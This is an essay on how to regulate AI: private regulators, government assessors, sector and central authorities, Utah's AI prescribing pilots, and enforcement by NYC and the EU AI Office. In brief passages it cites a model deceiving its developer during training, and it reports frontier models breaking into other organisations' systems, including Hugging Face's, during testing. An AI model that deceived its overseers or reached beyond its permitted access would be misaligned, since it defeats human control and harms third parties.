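In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose that the government set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, which would write detailed rules for its clients as well as enforce them.

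For example, a government might require that hospitals using X-ray programs miss no more than 8% of collapsed lungs. One private regulator might make the firms that sell these programs monitor every hospital's results, while another might require a second program to check the first. Each firm could choose the regulator whose method was cheaper or more convenient. The government could withdraw a regulator's licence if hospitals using its clients' programs missed more than 8%.

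Competition gives private regulators a reason to develop better and cheaper ways to supervise AI, and they can pay technical staff more than governments can. Using private regulators also lets the government concentrate on a few regulators instead of thousands of products.

Private regulators might compete by being lenient, as Gujarat's auditors did. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by checking results and withdrawing licences. That could work for programs that detect collapsed lungs, because hospitals see enough patients to measure how many cases a program misses. But a private regulator whose clients have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year would probably keep a clean record for decades, and would look just as good as one whose clients pose no risk.

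For such risks the government would have to judge the private regulators' methods rather than their results, which requires much of the expertise the system was meant to supply. A few well-known private regulators might guard their reputations more carefully than Gujarat's audit firms did. But Duflo and colleagues doubt that reputation is enough without oversight, given recent American experience with concentrated audit markets.

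### Could the state do the work itself?

Outside assessors are useful when a government has too many products to check. Khan questions whether this applies to frontier AI, which has roughly five leading developers in the United States. Government staff could assess these developers directly, without taking fees from them, and could use classified information about weapons and cyberattacks. The government might also be able to start doing this sooner than it could build and supervise a new industry of private assessors.

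A rough calculation supports Khan's point. The outside review of DeepMind's safety case covered one risk and took about four person-months. If a full assessment takes four times as long, it would require 16 person-months.

| | Assessments a year | Person-months | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five developers, two assessments each | 10 | 160 | About 13 |
| Five developers, eight assessments each | 40 | 640 | About 53 |
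| Twenty developers, twenty assessments each | 400 | 6,400 | About 533 |

If each member of staff costs $500,000 a year, including overheads, the staff in the first row would cost under $7 million a year, those in the second about $27 million and those in the third about $267 million. Khan estimates that the House draft implies funding of roughly $100 million a year for CAISI, enough for the first or second but not the third.

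Supporters of private assessment usually reply that the number of assessments will grow. Khan accepts that it could, as developers release more versions and use more models internally, and considers a mix of government and private assessment reasonable. But possible growth is a better reason to prepare private assessors than to rely on them from the start. There are still few developers, and a government that has assessed models itself will be better able to judge a private assessor's work.

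A shortage of experts is a more immediate obstacle than the number of models. Moving assessment out of government would not create more experts, because private assessors would have to recruit from the same small group, many of whom work for the developers. But private organisations can offer higher salaries and usually hire faster.

Another drawback of relying only on the state is that if its assessors overlook a danger, nobody else may be looking for it. Even if the government did the required assessment, developers could still be free to hire other testers, as OpenAI's plan allows.

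A mixed system could use the lessons from Gujarat. Government staff would carry out the tests that need classified information, while private assessors checked security and internal controls. CAISI would choose the assessor for each developer, and developers would pay into a common pool. With ten private audits a year, repeating a fifth of them would mean only two re-checks, so CAISI might reasonably repeat the most important tests from every audit. It could re-check a smaller share of audits as their number grew, but it would always need enough of its own experts to do the re-checks.

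## Sector regulators and a central AI authority

A government that does its own checks on AI has to decide which body should carry them out. It can use the regulators that already supervise fields such as medicine, banking and transport, or create one authority for all AI. Britain has mostly chosen sector regulators, while the EU divides the work between national authorities and its AI Office.

### Four premises and a chatbot

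The case for sector regulators rests on four premises:

- The risk of an AI system depends on what people use it for.
- Sector regulators understand those uses.
- They already have legal powers.
- One set of rules for each field spares companies from answering to two authorities.

All four hold fairly well for the X-ray program, but a general chatbot that people ask about their health, money and legal problems is a harder case.

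Much of the chatbot's risk depends on use. An invented fact is harmless in a short story and can kill a child when a parent has asked for a painkiller dose. But a single fault in the model can also cause harm in several fields at once. Suppose an update makes the chatbot agree more readily with its users. It tells one that stopping heart medication is fine, another that cashing in a pension is wise, and a third that a court summons can wait. If three regulators each receive 80 complaints and each investigates only after 100, none will investigate, even though 240 people have complained.

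Some risks arise before anyone uses a product. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the examples of a model that deceives its developer during training and an employee who sabotages a company's internal safety systems. A health or finance regulator would have no reason to monitor the company at that stage.

The second premise is the strongest. A medicines regulator knows which drug combinations are dangerous, while an AI specialist could miss one in a chatbot's answer. But a single conversation can cover several fields. Someone injured at work might ask the chatbot whether to keep taking strong painkillers, whether to accept the employer's settlement and where to invest the money. Three regulators could each find the answer in their own field acceptable, even though the chatbot should have advised against signing anything while on those painkillers.

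Whether regulators already have the necessary powers depends on how older laws define each field, so the same chatbot could face strict rules on some questions and none on others. In Britain, medical device law covers software that its maker intends for a medical purpose, so it may not cover a general chatbot whose developer tells users not to rely on it for diagnosis. A firm needs authorisation to recommend particular investments, but generally not to explain how pensions work. In England and Wales anyone may give legal advice, because the law reserves only certain activities, such as conducting litigation, for authorised lawyers.

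Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Embodied AI* that existing policies for industrial robots and autonomous vehicles do not cover all the risks from machines that learn and act in the physical world.

Relying on sector regulators can increase duplication rather than reduce it. The X-ray firm would benefit from dealing only with a medical regulator, but the chatbot's developer could face three authorities, each with its own test for how often the model invents facts. Companies that rent the model may also repeat one another's work. If 500 banks each spend $50,000 checking the same model, they spend $25 million on work that one body could largely do once. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that rules based on use can be at least as burdensome as rules for models, because the costs fall on businesses that want to adopt AI and may deter them.

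The argument for sector regulators is therefore convincing for products with one stated use and much less so for the general-purpose models underneath them.

### Cars in the United States and Europe

Even sector regulators can differ greatly in their approach. American and European authorities supervise the same cars, but only the European authorities approve a model before it goes on sale.

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards, and manufacturers certify that their own cars meet them. The agency buys and tests some cars, investigates defects and can order a recall. It wrote most of these standards with human drivers in mind, so they cover equipment such as brakes and airbags, not driving skill. A company generally doesn't need federal approval of automated driving software to sell it in a car with conventional controls, although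 states may require a permit to operate the car without a driver.

Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises, shows how slow this can be. NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021 after Teslas using Autopilot had crashed into parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the checks on whether drivers were paying attention. The repair itself was easy, since most owners received it as a software update over the internet. Four months later, the agency opened a new investigation into whether the repair had worked.

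European manufacturers need type approval. To get it, the manufacturer gives a national authority its technical documents and sample vehicles, and a designated laboratory tests the vehicles or witnesses the manufacturer's tests. Approval in one EU country is valid in all. The manufacturer then certifies that each car matches the approved type, and the authority checks that production stays consistent. European authorities can also order recalls.

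Which approach catches more faults depends on how common the faults are. Suppose a manufacturer plans to sell 100,000 cars that each travel 15,000 kilometres a year, and an approval test covers one million kilometres.

| Fault causes a serious crash once every | Chance that the test reveals it | Crashes if the cars go on sale |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 km | Almost certain | About 41 a day |
| 10 million km | About 10% | About 150 a year |

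Testing before sale is extremely valuable for catching common faults, which could injure hundreds of people before a recall. It will probably miss rarer faults, which only crash reports from a large fleet are likely to reveal. An authority that can both test before sale and collect crash reports is in a better position than one limited to either method.

#### UN rules and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

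A United Nations forum writes vehicle rules that many countries adopt. Its first binding rules for automated driving took effect in 2021 and covered a single function, keeping a car in its lane in slow motorway traffic. The forum later raised the speed limit for that function from 60 to 130 kilometres an hour.

Negotiators then drafted broader rules for automated driving systems, with a vote scheduled for June 2026. UN vehicle regulations usually take effect about six months after adoption, so the new rules could not apply before early 2027. The draft has two versions, one for countries with type approval and one that also suits countries with self-certification, such as the United States. Both rely on the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case, tests and monitoring on the road, so countries can agree on what evidence a manufacturer needs even if they disagree about who should judge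 it.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, passed in May 2024, a vehicle must have government authorisation before it can legally drive itself. A company must take responsibility for how the vehicle drives, and the person in the driving seat is not liable for driving offences while the system is in control. The government has aimed to bring the full regime into force in the second half of 2027, with small pilots of taxi- and bus-like services from spring 2026.

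Unlike most AI laws, the Act also specifies how safe a system must be. Authorised vehicles must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Parliament has made the kind of public decision about acceptable risk that Levy and Perl recommend, but it is difficult to show that a vehicle meets the standard. Britain has about five road deaths for every billion miles driven. By the rule of three, a company's vehicles would have to drive about 600 million miles without a death to show that they do better than that. Showing that they match careful drivers, who are presumably safer than average, would take even more. The authorities will have to rely heavily on data from less serious crashes, simulations and the company's safety case.

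### Staged permission in Utah

Utah is testing a way to gather evidence from real use while limiting how many people a fault can harm. In October 2026 the state began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults without a doctor's visit. The service starts at $4.99 a month, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. Supervision becomes lighter in three stages:

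1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out.
2. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day.
3. After that, a physician checks a sample every week.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the system can choose only from approved skin treatments and does not handle severe acne. It must also turn away pregnant patients or refer them to a physician.

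The state's general description of such pilots is stricter in some respects. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, two independent physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage. A pilot can move to the next stage only if physicians agree with the AI at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases and the system has never missed a condition that should have stopped it. In the last stage, auditors check at least 10% of prescriptions every month.

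The number of cases matters as much as the 95% threshold. A system that physicians would agree with 93% of the time in the long run has about a 29% chance of reaching 95% agreement over 100 cases, but only about a 4% chance over 500. Sampling is also slow to find rare mistakes. If the system makes a dangerous mistake in one of every 1,000 prescriptions and issues 2,000 a month, a 10% sample will take about five months on average to include one, and by then about ten patients will have received a dangerous prescription. Companies must report severe harm within 24 hours, which returns the pilot to full review, but someone first has to connect the harm to the prescription.

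These risks are tolerable for acne creams, which rarely do serious harm. The office says it becomes less willing to test a use as the possible harm gets larger and harder to undo. Staged permission would be a poor way to find out whether a model can cause a catastrophe, since one of the first 100 users could cause it.

Two features of the scheme address weaknesses in other regimes. First, permission lasts at most 12 months, with up to two extensions of the same length, so a company that wants to continue has a reason to produce results. Drug companies often have no such reason once a product is on sale. Second, patients keep their right to sue, and the company must carry insurance or set aside its own money for claims.

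#### Who decides in Utah

The AI office can approve a pilot only if the head of the agency that regulates the field, usually the state's Division of Professional Licensing, also signs. This gives a sector regulator a role in the approval, but it does not guarantee that the people with the most medical knowledge make the final decision.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board asked for an earlier pilot to be suspended, in which an AI from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said the AI office and the licensing division refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. It also noted that the board's role was advisory.

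The early results support neither alarm nor a quick move to lighter supervision. In the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The sample was small and the physicians worked for Doctronic, so the state ordered an independent review. The State of Utah also told the board in a presentation that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with one another. This makes the 91% figure look better, but agreement does not show that patients did well.

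The state did tighten the pilot. Doctronic could originally move to the second stage after 250 renewals in total. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that the pilot covered 192 drugs, so the threshold averaged 1.3 renewals per drug. Each group of drugs now needs its own 250 renewals before it can advance. The state also removed two drugs from the list, and the medical board set up a working group that meets regularly with the AI office.

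Utah can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission. The AI office replies that its pilots do not interfere with the FDA's authority, but that leaves open whether the FDA has to approve the system.

### Shared principles in Britain

In 2023 the British government chose to have existing regulators apply five common principles to AI: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way to challenge decisions. It did not put the principles into law, so regulators had to apply them with the powers they already held.

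The government promised a central team to coordinate regulators and £10 million to build their skills, which would be £1 million each if divided equally among ten regulators. In May 2024 the House of Commons science committee called the sum "clearly insufficient" compared with the British revenues alone of leading AI developers, according to Wired-Gov. That February, the government had agreed to the committee's request from the previous summer to examine where regulators lacked powers, Wired-Gov reported.

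According to UKAuthority's *MPs committee sounds warning on AI governance*, the committee thought regulation by sector was right but wanted the next government to be ready to legislate if regulators' powers proved inadequate. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, had already identified a more basic gap in 2023. Some important fields, including recruitment, have no regulator that supervises the whole field. If a hiring program treats women unfairly, the data protection and equality authorities can each act on part of the problem, but nobody is responsible for checking such programs before employers use them.

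Two parliamentary committees asked for much more in the autumn of 2026. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights criticised the fragmented system of regulators in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee wants a new oversight body "with teeth" that covers the entire AI supply chain, according to *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026). *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee's 20 recommendations include a duty to look for and address risks, which would apply to developers and not just to the businesses that use their systems.

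The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) followed in November with a list of ten gaps, including the lack of a legal right to examine models, of independent checks on developers' safety claims, of controls on internal use, and of a power to stop a dangerous system. Most of these gaps concern what a developer does before its model reaches any particular sector, so giving the medicines or finance regulator more money would not close them.

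The UK government has moved cautiously. In September a spokesperson said that "we should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient" (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes a government struggling to agree on how far new rules should go and which risks they should address. By 2 December the government had decided to seek international agreement first, through its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, and to leave a dedicated AI law until later (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026).

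In October the British government proposed an addition to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). If Parliament passes the addition, Britain will have a central power over AI developers alongside its sector regulators. The government would find it difficult to enforce this power against a company with no staff or sales in Britain.

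### Divided supervision in the EU

The EU already has a mixed system. The original AI Act gave the AI Office powers over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The 2026 amendments extended those powers to systems built by another company in the same group, and made the office the only supervisor of most of these systems. They also gave it responsibility for AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. The table shows who enforces the AI Act, or the sector law that replaces most of it.

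| System | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | AI Office |
| A chatbot from the model's developer | AI Office |
| A hiring program that a separate company builds on a rented model | National market surveillance authority |
| An X-ray program, even one from the model's developer | National authority for medical devices |
| A bank's own program for deciding who gets a loan | National financial supervisor |
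| AI that steers a car | Vehicle authorities, under vehicle law |

National authorities also continue to supervise AI systems for critical infrastructure and the courts, and those provided by the police or border agencies. These exceptions follow the argument for sector regulators, since an authority that understands power grids should judge the software that controls them. The AI Office's share follows the argument for a central authority, since a national authority would have trouble judging a developer's chatbot without access to the underlying model, which the AI Office already supervises.

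Supervision of a general chatbot falls mostly to the AI Office, so one body can see complaints about medical, financial and legal answers together. But the AI Act requires little of an ordinary chatbot beyond transparency, so sector law still matters when an answer is bad. If the developer starts selling the chatbot for diagnosing patients, it becomes a medical device and a different authority supervises it.

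Responsibility for supervision can also be split within a single case. The AI Office supervises the company that provides a system, while national authorities supervise an unrelated employer or hospital that uses it. If a hospital's chatbot sends seriously ill patients home, the AI Office would examine the developer and a national authority would examine the hospital. Each might conclude that the organisation the other supervises was mainly at fault.

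A national authority that suspects a system under the AI Office's supervision of breaking the law can ask the office to act. Under the European Union's July regulation, the office must say whether it will act without undue delay, and within four months at most. Replies should rarely take that long, but the regulation sets no shorter limit for urgent cases referred in this way. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice to 50 people a day, about 6,000 people could receive it in the four months before the national authority gets an answer.

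The amendments also try to reduce duplication. Perlo and colleagues had described the overlap between the AI Act and the EU's machinery law as confusing in the case of robots, and machinery now falls almost entirely under its own law. For other products, the Commission can lift particular AI Act duties where sector law protects people equally well. It must also request technical standards that cover both sets of rules, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. A company that follows one of these standards would not need to prove the same thing twice. But guidance on how the laws fit together is not due until August 2027, and every exception creates another boundary that companies and authorities have to interpret.

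### A single agency or a shared pool of experts

A single AI agency would solve several problems the chatbot exposed. It would receive all 240 complaints, test the model once, and cover fields such as recruitment that have no regulator of their own. But it would need radiologists to judge the X-ray program, and pilots and aviation engineers to judge the runway camera. It would have to either hire these experts, duplicating the sector regulators' staff, or ask those regulators for advice, leaving the X-ray firm waiting for two authorities.

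The agency's job is more manageable if it supervises only the largest developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose this approach, which they call entity-based regulation. The rules would apply to a company based on its total spending on AI research or computing, not the properties of any one model. They count only five to ten such companies in the United States. They point to o1-mini, a small model OpenAI released in September 2024, which beat many larger models at writing code but almost certainly used too little computing power in training to reach the threshold in a California bill of that year. A rule for companies would have covered OpenAI anyway, along with activities that involve no particular model, such as protecting research secrets.

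Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold, like others based on a company's size, would miss small groups with dangerous models. It also deliberately leaves narrow systems such as the X-ray program to other rules. A central authority of this kind would add to sector regulators instead of replacing them.

Sector regulators would still need people who understand AI, and a central pool could lend them these experts. Suppose there are ten regulators, and in any month each has a 20% chance of facing a case that needs three AI experts. If every regulator hires its own, they need 30 experts in total, but only six are busy in an average month. A shared pool of 12 could handle four cases at once, which would be enough in about 97% of months.

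That calculation assumes the cases are unrelated. If a faulty update to a widely used model causes trouble in all ten sectors in the same month, the pool has less than half the staff it needs. The shortage would be less serious than it sounds, because one investigation of the model could serve all ten regulators. But they would need somebody with the authority to set priorities, or each would demand that its case come first.

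The AI Act's scientific panel gives the EU a small pool of independent experts. Member states can ask the panel for help but may have to pay the same fees as the Commission. Charging for each use discourages trivial requests, but could also discourage a poorly funded authority from seeking help with a serious problem.

Lending experts leaves the decision with the sector regulator, which is both the main advantage and the main risk. A borrowed expert could find that the X-ray program misses more collapsed lungs after an update, and the medical regulator would know how dangerous that is for patients. But the regulator could ignore a warning it did not understand, much as Utah's officials were free to reject the medical board's advice. Requiring the regulator to publish its reasons whenever it overrules the experts would make their warnings harder to ignore without giving them a veto.

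The pool's outside experts can examine a general-purpose model's training and internal tests only if the developer cooperates or the law compels it to. A central authority with a legal right to that evidence could examine the model once and share its findings with the sector regulators, which would then test only the uses in their own fields. In the example of the 500 banks, the financial regulator could rely on the shared findings about invented facts and ask each bank only how its staff check the answers they give to customers.

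## Inspection, detection and penalties after release

Some government authority has to check AI products again after they go on sale, because updates and new settings can make the original evidence out of date. A firm that already has permission to sell also has less reason to look for faults, and it may stop monitoring its product unless it expects someone to notice.

### When breaking a rule pays

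The economist Gary Becker set out the standard theory of deterrence in 1968. In its simplest form, a company that cares only about money obeys a rule if

probability of detection × penalty > gain from breaking the rule

Under the EU's AI Act, the maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer of such models with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million for skipping required safety tests, even if skipping them saved it only €20 million.

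- Maximum fine: 3% × €10 billion = €300 million
- Detection needed: €20 million ÷ €300 million ≈ 6.7%

The AI Office would therefore need to catch slightly more than one offender in 15. This is harder than it sounds, because "detection" here covers several steps. Suppose the office examines one developer in five, its staff recognise a breach half the time, and half of the breaches they recognise end in a fine. The overall probability of a fine is then 20% × 50% × 50% = 5%, so the developer does better by skipping the tests. If the staff recognised 70% of breaches, the probability would rise to 7% and the tests would be worth running.

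Deterrence depends just as much on the size of the fine. If the developer expects a fine of €30 million instead of the maximum, the probability of detection has to exceed 67% to deter it. A smaller developer with a turnover of €100 million could be fined at most €15 million, which is less than it saves, so the fine would not deter it even if detection were certain.

Time limits also affect the probability. Draft EU rules give the AI Office five years to impose a fine. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that six kinds of investigative step would each restart the period, up to a limit of ten years. If the office has a 2% chance of discovering a breach in any year, it has a 9.6% chance over five years, which is enough to deter the large developer, but only a 5.9% chance over three.

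The formula leaves out some reasons to comply. Many managers obey rules that they could profitably break, and bad publicity can drive away a company's customers. Managers also must guess the probability of detection, so one well-publicised fine may influence companies that the regulator has never visited.

### What inspections achieve

The effect of inspections is hard to measure because regulators tend to visit the worst workplaces. A simple comparison of inspected and uninspected workplaces could therefore make inspections appear to cause accidents. Choosing which workplaces to inspect at random avoids this problem.

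*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces in California that had received random inspections with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. In testimony to the US Congress, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower costs for compensating injured workers. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales or credit ratings.

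The same researchers later found a smaller effect in a much larger trial, described in Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. The trial covered 13,251 American workplaces with high injury rates that entered a federal inspection lottery between 2001 and 2010. Workplaces chosen in the lottery had 3% fewer serious injuries over the year they were chosen and the next three. Inspectors reached only about 80% of them, and the estimated reduction at the inspected workplaces was 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. Each inspection cost the agency about $3,400, or roughly $4,250 per serious injury avoided.

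The result of this trial falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.07). The estimate may also be too low, because inspectors visited, within the following three years, 24% of the workplaces that had not been chosen. Even so, the trial is a reason not to expect every inspection programme to match the 9% found in California.

An experiment in Gujarat had more disappointing results. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with the state's environmental regulator to double the inspection rate for a group of factories, assigning the extra visits at random. According to an earlier version of the study, these factories became more than twice as likely to be inspected and to be cited for breaking pollution standards. But they only slightly improved their compliance.

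This is probably because the extra inspections went to the wrong factories. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year but might visit those it expected to pollute most ten times. Random visits were less likely to reach extreme polluters, the only plants that usually faced heavy costs for breaking the rules. Using data on 10,000 interactions between plants and the regulator, Duflo and colleagues estimated that an average inspection in the experimental group cost a plant about half as much as one in the comparison group. In their simulations, inspections the regulator assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

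The American and Indian studies covered different industries and harms, so any explanation for the gap between their results is tentative. One plausible reason is that workplace accidents already cost employers money, so an inspector who points out an unguarded machine may be identifying a problem worth fixing anyway. A factory that cleans its waste water, by contrast, pays the whole cost while most of the benefit goes to people downstream. It therefore needs a stronger threat of punishment, which moderate polluters in Gujarat rarely faced. The experiment raised the probability of detection for many plants whose expected penalty was close to zero.

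For AI, these results favour targeted inspections when the regulator has good information. Suppose 50 of 1,000 hiring programs break the law and an agency can inspect 100. If it chose at random, it would find about five of them. With information that tripled its success rate, it would find 15. Some random inspections are still useful, because an agency that only follows up known suspicions cannot discover where its information is wrong. Duflo and colleagues found that Gujarat's regulator knew little about how much plants were polluting. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a regulator can inspect all of them.

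### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City has one of the longest records of enforcing a law specific to AI. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires an independent bias audit of software that screens job candidates or employees seeking promotion. Since July 2023, employers have had to renew the audit every year, publish the results and tell applicants that they use the software.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. For the hiring program that shortlisted 40% of men and 32% of women, the women's ratio would be 0.8. In American discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is often a warning sign, but the New York law sets no minimum, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply.

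*Null Compliance* (2024) reports an early test of compliance with the law. In the autumn of 2023, 155 students acted as job seekers and searched for the required documents from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

These figures do not show how many employers broke the law, because a missing audit might mean a breach, an exempt tool or no tool at all. Outsiders could not tell which, so the study calls the result "null compliance". The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same program in different ways, and only one would need an audit. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the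 law did not apply to them, a claim outsiders could not check.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that employers did publish were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, had ratios below that level. Some of their clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

The deterrence formula helps explain why. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. If the only cost of complying is a $20,000 audit, a detection probability of about 4% is enough to deter a violation. But suppose the audit shows a ratio of 0.6, and publishing it would add $1 million to the employer's expected losses from discrimination lawsuits. The employer would save money by hiding the audit even if the city were certain to detect the violation within a year.

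#### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the first two years of enforcement. The review called the work of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

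The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. If all 17 were real breaches, the department had detected about 6% of them. The department had neither followed its own procedure for reviewing audits nor consulted the city's technology office. All 32 companies had published audits, so the review missed any employer that had broken the law by publishing nothing.

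Better enforcement would solve only some of these problems:

| Problem | Cause | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Employers decide whether the law covers their tool | Law | Make employers register each tool and justify any exemption |
| No limit on unequal results | Law | Set a minimum impact ratio |
| Employers have the duties, but vendors usually hold the model and its training data | Law | Give vendors duties too, probably through state or federal law |
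| Complaints do not reach the department | Enforcer | Train helpline staff and track each complaint |
| Reviews miss faulty audits | Enforcer | Use technical experts and ask for demonstrations of the tools |

It is less clear whether the law or the department is to blame for the lack of investigations without a complaint. *Null Compliance* states that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, whereas the Comptroller concluded that the department has this power but rarely uses it. Either way, complaints are a poor way to find breaches, because rejected applicants often don't know that software made or influenced the decision. Few would complain even if the helpline worked perfectly.

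The department replied that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is weak reassurance, because it had hardly looked for non-compliance. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding breaches without them. Those two steps might have raised the chance of detecting breaches more than better handling of the few complaints it received.

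WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained more money and staff, a new Research and Analytics Division, and a commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. Algorithmic decision-making is one of the commissioner's early priorities. These changes could correct many of the department's faults, but even an excellent department could not use this law to stop an employer from using a properly audited tool with a ratio of 0.5. That would require action under other discrimination laws.

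### The AI Office's powers and their first use

The European Commission's AI Office has much stronger powers over general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to:

- demand documents and other information from developers
- evaluate a model and require access to it, as Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, describes
- interview a company's staff during an investigation, according to ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026)
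- require a developer to reduce a risk
- impose fines
- restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases, as a Commission spokesman confirmed in September, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*

Access and interviews matter because documents alone may not reveal a breach. For example, a developer's file might include a rule that two people must approve any copying of a model's weights, but an engineer could tell the office whether anyone follows it.

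The Commission has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. This could raise the probability of detection considerably, because many employees may know about a breach that an inspector would miss. If 200 people know that a developer skipped its tests, and each independently has a one in 1,000 chance of reporting it, there is an 18% chance that at least one will. That is well above the 6.7% in the earlier example, provided the office acts on the report. If only ten people know, the chance falls to 1%, so a company might limit knowledge of a breach to a few people.

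Other companies can report problems too. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office has set up a complaint tool and a separate channel for firms that build on someone else's model. The X-ray firm could use this channel if the developer of its rented model refused to explain an update.

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the office asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright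 rules. The office sent no safety request to some developers of advanced models because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI and Anthropic. The requests came after the two companies' models broke into other organisations' systems during testing, including Hugging Face's. The companies had already disclosed some documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

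It is uncertain whether the office could punish either company for these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test environment, since the Act generally exempts testing before release. Asking the companies questions is a sensible first step, because the answers may show whether they broke a duty that clearly applies, such as protecting a model already on the market. But requests for information are weak evidence that the office can enforce the rules. As of early December, it was not publicly known to have issued a fine or restricted a model.

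### Escalating penalties

Regulators often begin with questions and warnings instead of the largest fine. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite describe enforcement as a pyramid. A regulator first tries to persuade a company to comply. If that fails, it moves up to warnings, then fines, and finally the suspension or loss of a licence. It should seldom need the most severe penalties, because companies that know it can impose them have a reason to cooperate early.

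The AI Act allows a similar progression. The AI Office can talk to a developer informally and then send a formal request. If the developer does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and fine the developer for ignoring it. The Commission can also evaluate the model, ask for specific safety measures, and impose the 3% fine if the developer still does not comply. Restricting or recalling the model is the last resort.

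Starting gently saves work and encourages companies to be open. OpenAI itself reported the Hugging Face breach to the office. If every such report led straight to a €300 million fine, the next developer might stay silent. The method also suits frontier AI because a regulator deals with the same few developers repeatedly and can remember which ones kept their promises. New York's department, by contrast, supervises thousands of employers and may deal with most of them only once.

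An enforcement pyramid works badly when it lacks mid-level penalties. In Gujarat, where only extreme polluters had much reason to fear punishment, moderate fines for moderate breaches might have made the extra inspections more effective.

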